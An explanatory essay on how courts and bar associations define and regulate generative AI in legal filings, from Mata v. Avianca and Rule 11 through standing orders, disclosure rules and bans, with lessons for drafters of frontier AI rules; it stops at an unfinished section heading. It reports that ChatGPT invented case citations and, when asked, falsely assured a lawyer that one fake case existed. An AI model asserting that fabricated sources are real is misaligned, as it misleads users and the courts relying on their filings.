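# How courts, bar associations and institutions define the AI use they regulate, and what that teaches drafters of frontier AI rules

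## What court orders and bar opinions on AI are, and how to compare them

Since May 2023, judges, courts and bar associations in the United States, Canada and elsewhere have written rules and advice on the use of AI in legal work. Most deal with generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Most also respond to lawyers and litigants filing papers that cite nonexistent court decisions. Each author had to decide what counts as AI, what a person who uses it must do, and how anyone would find out whether that person had done it. Courts began making these choices before legislators, who face them when they write laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

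### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The case reached a federal court in Manhattan, where Avianca asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss it as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what followed.

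Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then to supply cases that had reached that conclusion, and it generated them. Schwartz could not appear in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting paper and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited.

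Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to file copies. On April 25 he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", bore the names of real appellate judges and a docket number that belonged to another case. It began as a wrongful death claim and then became a claim by a passenger who had been denied boarding. Schwartz had already looked for the full decision and not found it, but he did not admit the source of the cases until May 25. On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion.

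Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he didn't need a rule about AI to punish the lawyers. He added that the record would have looked quite different had they admitted the truth in March or April, so he was punishing their failure to do so as much as their research. Other judges had already begun to act by then. *The New York Times* reported the affair on May 27, and three days later Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023).

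### Why language models invent citations

A made-up reference of this kind is a hallucinated citation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. The researchers prove that its rate of producing errors is at least about twice its error rate on a simpler task, sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid. The exact bound subtracts the ratio of valid to invalid answers and a measure of miscalibration, both small in the cases they have in mind. Where a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, the model sorts badly unless the fact appeared often enough in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

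Case citations are similar facts. A reader can't tell from the name *Greenleaf v. Garlock* that the decision begins at page 352 of volume 174 of the Federal Reporter's third series. ChatGPT placed one of its fake cases at page 366 of the same volume, inside that decision. Famous cases avoid this problem because they are mentioned so often. Grossman, Grimm and Brown observe that ChatGPT 3.5 reliably connected *Obergefell v. Hodges* with same-sex marriage, as thousands of sentences in its training data do. But when they asked for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, they got a citation to a Texas medical malpractice decision.

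The second stage, post-training, should correct this but often does not. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them will guess. Asking the model to check itself does not help much either. When Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT generated the reply that it "does indeed exist".

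It is unclear how far better models will solve the problem of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, along with evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Both can be true, because a model can decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. Lawyers interviewed in July 2025 for Martinson's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (2025) expected nearly hallucination-free tools within six to 18 months. That period is almost over, and 1,264 of the 2,203 court matters in a tracker cited by *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) date from 2026, though the count rises with the number of users as well as with the tools' error rate.

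### What a signature already promises

Castel relied on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, which governs papers filed in civil cases in US federal courts. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every pleading, motion and similar paper. By signing, that person certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper has no improper purpose, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation, and that its denials of fact have a reasonable basis. The certification also covers later reliance on the paper, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps defending it breaks the rule again. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law and that LoDuca had made no inquiry.

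A statement of law that is merely wrong does not breach Rule 11. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the signer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, after which the judge can impose a penalty if the filing was objectively unreasonable. When a judge acts unprompted, as Castel did, precedent in the federal appeals court for New York sets a higher standard, and the judge must find subjective bad faith. Castel based that finding partly on "conscious avoidance", meaning that the lawyers knew the cases were probably fake and deliberately avoided confirming it. Any penalty must be no greater than deterrence requires. Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but signing a discovery paper carries a similar promise under Rule 26(g).

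Grossman, Grimm and Brown, one of them a retired federal judge, conclude that AI orders mostly repeat duties that lawyers already owe. They see little that a single judge's order could add if Rule 11 does not deter a lawyer. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Judge Peter Kang of California replies that lawyers facing sanctions keep pleading that they did not know generative AI could produce false information. He regards a published order as a way to teach them. An order may also have a legal effect. Castel noted that a prior warning counts towards a finding of bad faith, which a judge must make to impose sanctions unprompted.

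The objection that these orders are redundant is therefore strongest against those that only make lawyers promise to check their citations. It is much weaker against orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use, because Rule 11 doesn't require signers to name the software they used to prepare a brief, though this doesn't show that disclosure helps judges.

### Who issues the rules, and what backs them

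Four kinds of legal instrument carry most of these rules, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | One judge | Lawyers and self-represented litigants in that judge's cases | Striking the filing, fines, referral to the state bar |
| Local rule | A whole court, after public notice and comment | Everyone who files in that court | The court's power to sanction |
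| Practice direction | A court, in Canada and some other countries | Everyone who files in that court | The court's general control of its proceedings |
| Bar ethics opinion | A bar association | Nobody directly; it advises lawyers | Discipline under the conduct rules it interprets, up to loss of licence |

A judge issues a standing order under inherent authority over the cases before the court. The judge can do so without consultation, which explains how Starr could act within three days, but the order doesn't apply in other judges' courtrooms. By February 2024 some federal districts had two or three different AI orders, according to Law360. Paul Grimm, the retired judge, warned there that lawyers who move between courts would accidentally violate one judge's order or another's. Some judges specify penalties, such as Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of Pennsylvania, who lists referral to the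 state bar and monetary sanctions, as Martinson reports.

Litigants have begun to contest this authority. In April 2026, in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff in Colorado argued that Judge Nina Wang's order on AI compelled speech, denied due process and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected these objections as meritless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) excerpts the ruling. It is weak precedent because Wang was upholding her own order, but it shows which objections drafters should expect.

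Local rules take longer to make. A majority of a district's judges must adopt them. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, they must also be consistent with Acts of Congress and the national rules, and courts may make them only after notice and an opportunity for public comment. Grossman, Grimm and Brown prefer this route because outsiders can point out a bad definition before it takes effect. Canadian courts used practice directions, which are published instructions on procedure. In June 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba and the Supreme Court of Yukon each told filers to say how, or for what purpose, they had used AI.

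Bar ethics opinions work differently, because a bar association interprets duties that already exist. The best known is Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation. Issued in July 2024, it applied the duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative tools, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The association cannot take away a lawyer's licence, but state licensing authorities can, under conduct rules that most states model on the association's. This system does not cover self-represented litigants, who hold no licence, whereas Rule 11 and most standing orders apply to lawyers and non-lawyers alike.

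### How many there are

In February 2024 Law360 counted 23 standing orders on AI, issued by about 2% of more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. More than a third were issued from May to July 2023, the months around the *Mata* sanctions. In November 2025 the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* that hundreds of state and federal judges had some order, rule or guidance on AI.

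The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a broader tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. It tags 739 entries as concerning generative AI, 58 as concerning any AI, 161 as requiring disclosure or verification and 5 as prohibiting use. One entry can carry several tags, and the tracker includes court decisions as well as rules, so these figures are not counts of orders. For example, 169 entries record consequences for lawyers or law firms and 123 for parties. The tracker also covers state courts, which Law360 left out, so the jump from Law360's count of 23 overstates the growth. The mix of tags is more informative than the totals, since 402 entries are tagged as suggesting caution, two and a half times as many as are tagged as requiring disclosure or verification.

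### Five questions for comparing the rules

Rules that look alike can impose quite different duties. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Which tools does the rule cover?
2. Which uses trigger it?
3. Which documents and people does it reach?
4. What must people disclose, certify or verify?
5. How would anyone find a breach?

Many judges write "AI" where they seem to mean generative AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order search results for decades. A lawyer who must disclose any "use of AI" may therefore have to disclose an ordinary search without realizing it. Other judges name products, but names can go out of date: several orders from 2023 list Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini by February 2024. A third option is to define the technology by what it does. Justice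 Grace Hanlon of Chautauqua County, New York, covers AI "capable of generating new content" in response to a prompt, after learning from a large reference database.

What triggers a rule can matter more than how it defines AI. Greenberg Traurig describes a rule by Judge Vernon Broderick of Manhattan that requires parties to disclose any generative AI used in preparing a document, but to certify the result only if the tool helped draft it. Using AI only for research requires no certificate. The failure in Mata began as research, as Schwartz conceded under questioning. A lawyer who took only case names from a chatbot and wrote every sentence unaided could cause the same harm without triggering a rule that covers only drafting, though Rule 11 would still apply.

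A rule's reach depends on which documents and which people it covers. Justice Nancy Bannon of the New York Supreme Court asks for a certificate with submissions on motions, hearings and trials, and extends the duty to letters, while many other judges refer simply to documents filed with the court. Rules also differ on which lawyers are responsible when the signer didn't write the paper, as when LoDuca signed one that Schwartz had written. Judge John Cronan of Manhattan puts the duty on every lawyer whose name appears in the signature block. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of California requires lead trial counsel to verify AI-generated content personally. Maura Grossman criticised that requirement in Law360 because the lead lawyer in a large case seldom checks the citations.

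Disclosure, certification and verification are separate duties, and a rule may impose any combination of them. The federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan tells filers to review and verify computer-generated content but doesn't require disclosure. Judge Cronan requires a signed account of the steps taken to check the authorities and facts that the tool supplied. Judge Bannon, like Judge Wang in Colorado, requires a certificate even from people who used no AI, so they breach the rule if they leave it out. The more a judge asks for, the closer the rule comes to requiring lawyers to reveal work product, the preparatory material they may normally keep from the other side.

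The duties differ most on the last question. Anyone with a legal database can look for a fake case, and Avianca's lawyers exposed the ones cited against their client within 14 days. A missing certificate is visible on the docket. A false statement that no AI was used can't be checked in these ways, and AI-text detectors were unreliable when the first orders appeared. Grossman, Grimm and Brown cite an experiment in which one detector wrongly flagged the work of non-native English speakers, and they note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Kang and Martínez-Olguín advise lawyers to keep their prompts in case the prompts become relevant. Saved prompts give a judge something to inspect, as Schwartz's chat history did for Castel, but something else must raise suspicion first.

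## The first four US orders, May and June 2023

Three more judges issued orders within days of Starr's order of May 30, 2023. Michael Baylson in Philadelphia issued his on June 6. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* gives June 8 as the date for both Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago and Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, a federal court for disputes over tariffs and imports, though Fuentes dates his own rule to May. The four judges had much the same chatbots in mind but wrote four different rules, and most of the difference is in a few words.

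### What each judge wrote

Starr changed his wording after posting it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* preserves the first version, which required every attorney to certify that "no portion of the filing was drafted by generative artificial intelligence", or that a human being had checked the AI's language using print reporters (bound volumes of court decisions) or traditional legal databases. That certificate covered one finished filing. Under the later text, which Grossman, Grimm and Brown quote, lawyers and self-represented litigants file the certificate with their notice of appearance, the form by which they enter a case. They promise that AI will draft no portion of any filing or that a human will check whatever it drafts. The change cut the paperwork to one certificate per case, but signers now make a promise about filings not yet written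 and have nothing further to file when a chatbot helps with one.

Starr's template, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, joins the two promises with "or" in a single sentence, and the signer doesn't choose between them. Ropes & Gray summarised the certificate as a declaration of whether AI will draft any part of the filings, but signing the template doesn't disclose this. In effect, the order imposes a duty to verify, which lawyers accept by signing. The template also lists quotations, citations, paraphrased assertions and legal analysis as kinds of language that AI might draft. Without that list, a lawyer could argue that a case name copied from a chatbot isn't "language".

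Starr named ChatGPT, Google Bard and Harvey.AI as examples of generative AI. Harvey.AI is built for lawyers, so specialist legal tools were not exempt. A party who believed that a platform was accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing could ask his permission to rely on it and explain why. None of the other three orders has such a clause. Ropes & Gray quotes Starr recommending the technology for form divorces, discovery requests, spotting errors and anticipating questions at oral argument. He excluded briefs because the systems make things up, and because a program has no sense of "duty, honor, or justice" to bind it as an oath binds a lawyer.

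Baylson's *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out its rule in one sentence, which applies to any complaint, answer, motion, brief or other paper in his cases. Anyone who has used "Artificial Intelligence", which the order neither defines nor illustrates, must disclose that it "has been used in any way in the preparation of the filing". That person must also certify the accuracy of every citation to the law or to the record (the evidence and documents in the case), including citations that a human found. Eugene Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, first described the order as concerning AI-generated documents, then corrected the description after commenters pointed out that it covers all use of AI. Ropes & Gray noted that lawyers had been using machine learning for years in contract analysis, research tools and technology-assisted review, which is software that sorts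 documents for relevance during discovery. Judge Gene Pratter of the same court later issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which repeats Baylson's wording almost exactly but narrows the rule by inserting "generative" and extends the duty to letters to the court.

Fuentes required anyone who used a generative AI tool "to conduct legal research or to draft documents for filing" to disclose the use, name the tool and describe how they used it. The order therefore covered legal research, the use that had failed in *Mata*. His original order, as The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces it, cites Schwartz's explanation that ChatGPT's output had included assurances that its content was reliable. Fuentes did not require a certificate, but wrote that he would continue to treat a Rule 11 signature as a statement by "living, breathing, thinking human beings" that they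 had read every authority they cited.

Vaden was worried about confidentiality. Companies in trade cases hand over prices and costs that their competitors must not see, and a lawyer who types those figures into a chatbot may be passing them to an outside company. His order applied to any submission containing text drafted with the help of a generative AI program "on the basis of natural language prompts", and gave ChatGPT and Google Bard as examples. The filer had to identify the program and the specific passages, and certify that using it had not disclosed confidential business information to anyone unauthorised. After that notice, any party could file any motion the court's rules allowed, so opposing counsel, whose client's data might have leaked, could help enforce the order. The order did not require lawyers to check the accuracy of the AI's text, so a lawyer could comply with it and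 still file a brief full of fake cases, which only Rule 11 would prohibit.

### One brief under four orders

Suppose a lawyer preparing a brief does four ordinary things: polishes the prose with the editing program Grammarly, searches Westlaw by typing a question in plain English, reads the AI summary above web search results, and has a chatbot draft one paragraph. The table below shows what the lawyer would have to do on a literal reading of each order, using Starr's revised wording and Fuentes's 2023 wording.

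| What the lawyer does | Starr | Baylson | Fuentes | Vaden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI | File the certificate on first appearing in the case | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Polishes prose with Grammarly | Check any sentence that the tool rewrote | Disclose AI use; certify every citation | Disclose the tool and manner, if it is generative and polishing counts as drafting | Nothing, unless a typed instruction produced the new wording |
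| Searches Westlaw in plain English | Nothing more | Disclose AI use; certify every citation | Nothing, if the search only finds existing documents | Nothing |
| Reads an AI summary above web results | Nothing more, unless its words or citations enter the brief | Disclose AI use; certify every citation | Disclose the tool and manner | Nothing, unless its words enter the brief |
| Drafts a paragraph with a chatbot | Check the paragraph | Disclose AI use; certify every citation | Disclose the tool and manner | Name the program, mark the paragraph, certify that no confidential information leaked |

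Grammarly is a hard case because it does several jobs. Correcting a comma is not drafting, but rewriting a whole sentence arguably is, and by August 2023 the company was advertising a "generative AI writing assistant". Whether Vaden's order applies depends on whether the lawyer used a natural language prompt. Typing "make this more formal" would count, but accepting a suggested correction would not. To comply, a lawyer would need to remember which feature had changed which sentence.

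The orders differ most on a Westlaw search, which uses AI to interpret the question and rank existing decisions, so it can't invent one. Baylson's order in Philadelphia requires the lawyer to disclose the search, because AI has played some part in preparing the brief. Starr's order in Dallas requires the lawyer to use a traditional legal database to check a chatbot's work. Brown, Walters and colleagues (2024) noted in *Standing Orders*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that legal research engines had since begun to write case summaries with AI, and that it was unclear whether an order covered these tools unless it addressed them.

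The web summary is an awkward case because the lawyer may never have asked for it. The judges could have foreseen this problem, since Grossman, Grimm and Brown cite a report that Google had added generative AI to its search engine by May 18, 2023, twelve days before Starr's order. Fuentes's order covers the summary because the lawyer is doing research with a generative tool. Vaden's doesn't, even if the lawyer takes a case name from the summary and builds an argument on it, because the AI drafted none of the brief's text. Starr's template might cover the case name as a "citation", depending on whether a name that a human retyped still counts as AI-drafted.

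All four orders cover a paragraph written by a chatbot, but they give the judge different information about it. Vaden would know which paragraph it was. Fuentes would know which tool the lawyer had used and how, but not necessarily where. Baylson would receive a statement that AI had been used, but the statement would be the same if the lawyer had only run a grammar check. Starr would learn nothing about the AI use, though a human should have checked the paragraph.

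The breadth of Baylson's order therefore undermines its purpose. If nearly every modern brief involves some AI, nearly every honest lawyer must file the disclosure, and the disclosure no longer helps a judge decide which briefs to examine closely. The order's other requirement, a certificate that every citation is accurate, remains useful. It doesn't depend on any definition of AI and could apply to all briefs.

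Vaden's definition is the most exact of the four, but his order applies only when a submission contains AI-drafted text, which leaves out part of the harm he wanted to prevent. If a lawyer pastes a competitor's price data into a chatbot, asks for a summary, and then writes the brief unaided, the data have left the lawyer's control, yet the lawyer owes neither disclosure nor certificate. Judge Kang of California dealt with this in July 2023 by regulating the input itself. His order, which Law360 quotes, requires lawyers and parties to respect protective orders and privilege in anything they submit to an AI tool while preparing a filing.

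### The critics and the judges

Grossman, Grimm and Brown quote all four orders in a critique published later in 2023. Besides the overlap with Rule 11, they object that the orders are vague, intrude on lawyers' protected work and will scare people away from useful tools, and that some are too broad. These objections don't apply equally to the four orders.

The objections about vagueness and overbreadth apply mainly to Baylson's order. The paper asks whether a lawyer must report using Grammarly, or a research database that uses AI to interpret queries but carries no risk of fake citations. Only Baylson's order clearly requires this, which makes it too broad. The paper also argues that rules of procedure should be technology-neutral, because word processors and search engines would soon have language models built in, and any order listing covered tools would then need constant revision.

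The objection about protected work is weak against Baylson's and Starr's orders, which don't require detail about how a lawyer used AI. It is stronger against Fuentes's original text, because a lawyer who reports asking a chatbot for the weak points in an argument about a filing deadline tells the other side which argument to attack. Vaden's order falls in between, because marking a paragraph as AI-drafted reveals how the lawyer worked but little about strategy.

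The critique bases the chilling effect on a description of lawyers as risk averse and technologically backward, and it offers no figures. Grossman later told Law360 that firms faced with a duty to save every prompt would tell their lawyers, "Just don't use it". This is plausible, but lawyers may also avoid chatbots because of *Mata* itself, and the critique doesn't separate the two causes. Its argument is stronger for self-represented litigants, who can't pay for legal databases and will use free general-purpose chatbots instead, so a burden on those tools falls mostly on them.

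The critique's claim of duplication extends beyond Rule 11. Model Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association already forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without informed consent, and according to the critique, entering confidential client information into a public chatbot breaks that rule. Rule 1.6 therefore covers part of Vaden's certificate, and the trade court's own rules cover more of it because they already require special care with non-public information. Vaden added the requirement of a signed statement, at a time when many lawyers had not considered that a prompt might be a disclosure.

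The paper instead proposes court-wide rules adopted after public comment, with plain notices until then. It does not object to a standing order that warns litigants about generative AI and the consequences of misleading the court. A court could put the same warning on its website for people without lawyers and tell them to check every citation. The paper also accepts one kind of disclosure. Courts could require self-represented litigants to say whether AI helped draft their filings, much as some bar ethics committees require disclosure when a lawyer has helped behind the scenes.

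Pratter later defended her order with nearly the same comparison, telling Law360 that it resembled her existing requirement that self-represented litigants disclose help from a lawyer who isn't appearing in the case. Unlike the critics, she applies the disclosure duty to lawyers too, because she wants them to have "skin in the game".

Kang defended published orders on the ground that they educate filers who would otherwise plead ignorance. He also hoped they would help public trust by showing that courts knew about the problem and would hold parties to basic standards. A warning of the kind that Grossman, Grimm and Brown accept would serve both purposes without requiring anyone to disclose anything, but it would only teach people who read it. Starr's certificate has an advantage here, since signers must attest that they have read his requirements, and he strikes the filings of anyone who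 doesn't file it. According to a defence of the order in The Texas Lawbook, signing a certificate may also make a lawyer who is cutting corners pause. This is a reason to require a signature, but it doesn't depend on knowing whether the lawyer used AI.

Fuentes answered his critics at more length than the other judges did. In the January 9, 2024 revision of his *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes*, he wrote that he was not trying to define generative AI and did not need to, and he called commentators' worries about the missing definition "overblown". He said lawyers knew exactly what he meant, so nobody had felt obliged to disclose the use of search engines, spelling or grammar checkers, Westlaw or Lexis, "and rightly so". He wanted the disclosure to help him confirm the accuracy of legal research, not to discourage the use of AI or bring extra scrutiny on briefs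 that contained it.

Some of this is persuasive. Lawyers read rules according to their purpose, and a judge who is present to interpret an order can leave more unsaid than a legislature can. But the evidence he offers is thin. If no one discloses a Westlaw search, it may be because lawyers understand the order or because they haven't read it. He also said a definition was unnecessary but then listed things that fall outside the rule, which largely defines what it covers. Even the list doesn't settle whether the rule covers the web summary, because a generative model produces it on a search engine's page.

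Fuentes also narrowed his requirement. Lawyers no longer had to name the tool or describe how they had used it, but they still had to disclose that they had used generative AI in research or drafting. He wrote that the requirement "is not and never was intended to compel disclosure of protected attorney work product", and warned that it might change again.

### What became of the orders

According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, Fuentes told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting in Chicago that he had withdrawn the order almost a year after issuing it because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. Experience had led him to agree with much of the critics' position. He had already removed the part that threatened protected work, so his final reasons applied to the rest of the order.

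By then, another judge in the same district, Iain Johnston, had tried something simpler. In December 2023, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Certification Eschewed by Another Judge* reported, he added a rule on AI that creates no new duty. Anyone who uses AI in connection with a court filing or a discovery paper must comply with Rules 11(b) and 26(g) and any other relevant rule, including ethical ones. Johnston describes such orders as "terse reminders" and cites Grossman, Grimm and Brown. The full text, on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, doesn't define AI, and neither does Baylson's order. The omission doesn't matter here, because a lawyer who is unsure whether Grammarly counts as AI owes the same duties either way. But Johnston learns nothing about AI use from the rule and gains no new tools.

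Johnston's solution did not address inconsistency between courtrooms. In February 2024, when Brown, Walters and colleagues compared the orders, lawyers in northern Illinois could face three different rules. Fuentes wanted disclosure of generative AI, Johnston wanted no disclosure, and Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Cole wanted disclosure of any "AI tool" used in research or drafting. A plain-English Westlaw search could therefore require disclosure in Cole's cases but not in Johnston's.

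Vaden's order covered only cases assigned to him, so it lapsed when he resigned in July 2025 to become deputy secretary of the US Department of Agriculture, as Bublé (2025) reported in *Trade Court Judge Sworn In As USDA Deputy Secretary*. His colleagues Restani and Kelly each issued an *Order on Artificial Intelligence* that refers readers to Vaden's order for background, repeats its operative terms almost exactly, and copies its examples, including the outdated name Google Bard.

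A third colleague corrected the most obvious omission on July 3, 2025, days before Vaden's departure. Choe-Groves (2025), *Standing Order on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, still applies to text drafted from natural language prompts but leaves out the product names. Filers must also describe how they used the program, a detail Fuentes had abandoned, and certify that they have reviewed the text and legal research for accuracy. Because only AI-drafted text triggers the order, a lawyer can still paste confidential data into a chatbot without having to file a certificate. The court as a whole has not adopted these requirements as a uniform rule. A March 2025 notice, the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice Before the Court*, refers lawyers to each judge's procedures and to Rule 11.

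It is uncertain whether Starr still requires his certificate. *Brantley David Starr*, a profile by the legal software company Ezel, lists no AI certificate among his key rules. Ezel checked the profile against the court's website on October 9, 2026, but a vendor's summary could easily leave the certificate out, so this is weak evidence that he has withdrawn it. He would have less need of it now, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) require parties throughout the district to disclose when they use generative AI to prepare a brief. The court's page for Starr's colleague Matthew Kacsmaryk keeps Starr's wording and still requires the certificate with a notice of appearance. Baylson's order has no end date, and it is unclear whether he still applies it.

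Newer orders show that the critique has not prevailed everywhere. On June 25, 2026, Judge Ernest Gonzalez of the Western District of Texas signed an order combining duties that judges in 2023 had mostly imposed separately. Under Gonzalez (2026), lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI, certify that they have independently verified anything it drafted or assisted with, and certify that using it has not exposed confidential or privileged information. He extended the certification requirement to all his cases, including civil ones.

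Some later orders are also as broad as Baylson's. One in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, revised in October 2025, requires disclosure of AI used in any capacity. Its model certificate, which lawyers sign under penalty of perjury, describes the document as "generated with the assistance of" a named tool. That wording is accurate enough for a chatbot draft, but a lawyer who had only run a grammar checker would have to swear to something misleading to comply. The order is stricter than Vaden's on confidentiality, because it forbids anyone to enter material under a protective order into an AI program, even if none of the program's output ends up in a filing.

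## Bans on AI and their exceptions for research tools

A few courts have banned AI instead of asking people to disclose it. Hulle (2023), in *AI Standing Orders Proliferate as Federal Courts Forge Own Paths*, reviewed 196 federal court websites and found official guidance from at least 14 courts. At least two of them (Judge Michael Newman's courtroom in Dayton, Ohio, and the Eastern District of Missouri) expressly prohibited AI. In June 2024, seven judges in the Western District of North Carolina banned AI in legal research. Lawyers were already using AI whenever they searched a legal database, so each court had to exempt some uses or some people from its ban. Those exemptions caused most of the trouble, even though a ban looks easier to follow than a disclosure rule because nobody has to describe their AI use.

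### Search engines that began to write

Newman's *Standing Order Governing Criminal Cases* (2024) forbids lawyers and self-represented litigants from using "Artificial Intelligence" to prepare any filing. Like Baylson, Newman doesn't define the term, so a literal reading would cover almost every modern search. He therefore exempts "information gathered from" legal search engines, such as Westlaw or LexisNexis, and internet search engines, such as Google or Bing. Penalties range from striking the paper to contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit, though dismissal wouldn't punish a criminal defendant. Newman also requires everyone in a case to tell him immediately if they discover AI in any document filed. Opposing lawyers have a motive to look, so this helps enforce the ban, though they can usually prove a breach only when the brief contains an obvious mistake.

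The exception made sense when search engines returned documents that other people had written and chatbots wrote new text. Google now does both on one page. A litigant who copies a sentence from the AI summary above the search results has gathered information from an internet search engine, which Newman allows, but copying ChatGPT's answer to the same question breaks the ban. The Volokh Conspiracy reads the order as clearly permitting AI search engines, and notes that Newman had applied it to AI that wrote a brief, not to a tool that finds material.

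Since August 27, 2025, Newman's order has also said that its purpose is to stop parties from citing false, misleading or hallucinated law, not to stop them from using AI tools such as legal search engines or Microsoft's office programs. This helps lawyers guess how he will apply the ban, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban's first sentence. Microsoft now offers an AI assistant, Copilot, that can draft a whole document inside Word. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, and cites only real cases, breaks the rule without causing the harm Newman describes. If the purpose governs, he has in effect written a duty to verify, which Rule 11 already imposes.

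Two judges in northern Ohio use nearly the same words. Judge Christopher Boyko keeps both exemptions. Magistrate Judge Jonathan Greenberg's *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel* has two undated versions, and he keeps both exemptions in the one that appears to be earlier. In the other, he narrows the ban from AI to generative AI, drops the exemption for Google and Bing, and says the ban covers AI Overviews, the summaries search engines now generate, because they "are a form of generative AI".

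Litigants do rely on these summaries. In October 2025 the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed a self-represented litigant's appeal in *Chastain v. City of Kansas City*, and Ropes & Gray reports that his brief had cited "AI overviews" from internet searches instead of specific cases. Under Newman's wording, he could argue that he had done nothing forbidden. Greenberg's new wording closes that gap, but it is awkward for anyone who uses Google, which may display an overview the user didn't request. It is unclear whether someone who reads the summary, then finds and reads the case it mentions, has used generative AI in preparing the filing.

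Greenberg still exempts Westlaw and LexisNexis by name, though he now judges Google by what it does. But legal research engines write summaries too, as Brown and colleagues noted, so his reason for excluding Google's AI Overviews also applies to part of what he exempts. Judge Kang in California anticipated this problem better in his July 2023 order. He defined generative AI by its ability to produce original content, exempted "traditional" legal research tools, and asked readers to interpret the rule in light of its purpose as the technology changed. He too gave Lexis and Westlaw as examples, but a reader can at least argue that a generated summary is not traditional research.

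### Missouri's ban on self-represented litigants

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri banned AI drafting only for litigants without lawyers. In April 2024 its page *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)* (2024) barred generative AI from drafting any portion of a pleading, written motion or other paper. The ban's wording did not mention self-represented litigants, so only its placement on that page limited it to them. The court named the same three products as Starr. Because the ban covered only drafting, a litigant could still ask a chatbot for cases and then write the brief unaided.

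Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* (2024) counted at least 22 court rules on AI and found that the Missouri rule was the only one to single out self-represented litigants for a ban. The article argued that the ban took a source of help from people without lawyers, in a state where lawyers are scarcer than the national average. It accepted that these litigants may not recognise a fake case, but recommended teaching them about the limits of chatbots instead of banning AI.

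A state case from the same period shows why a ban might not have protected them. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, decided in February 2024, the Missouri Court of Appeals ordered Jonathan Karlen, a business owner without a lawyer, to pay $10,000 after his submissions cited 22 fictitious cases. Karlen said he had hired a consultant he believed to be a lawyer, and had not known the consultant would use AI. The federal court's ban did not apply in state court, but someone who didn't know AI had written his brief could not have obeyed it anyway. A duty to look up every case would have exposed the fictitious ones, whoever had drafted the brief.

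The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri later replaced its ban with a notice that Ropes & Gray dates to September 24, 2024. The court now tells lawyers and self-represented litigants that they are responsible for what they file, "including any portion generated with artificial intelligence", and cites Rule 11. According to Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier*, the court doesn't require a certificate or ask filers to name their tools, and it has no penalties specific to AI. Judge Joshua Divine, however, requires a certificate like Starr's. The notice doesn't explain why the court changed its policy, so it is unclear whether Bloomberg Law's criticism influenced the decision.

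### Four approved services in North Carolina

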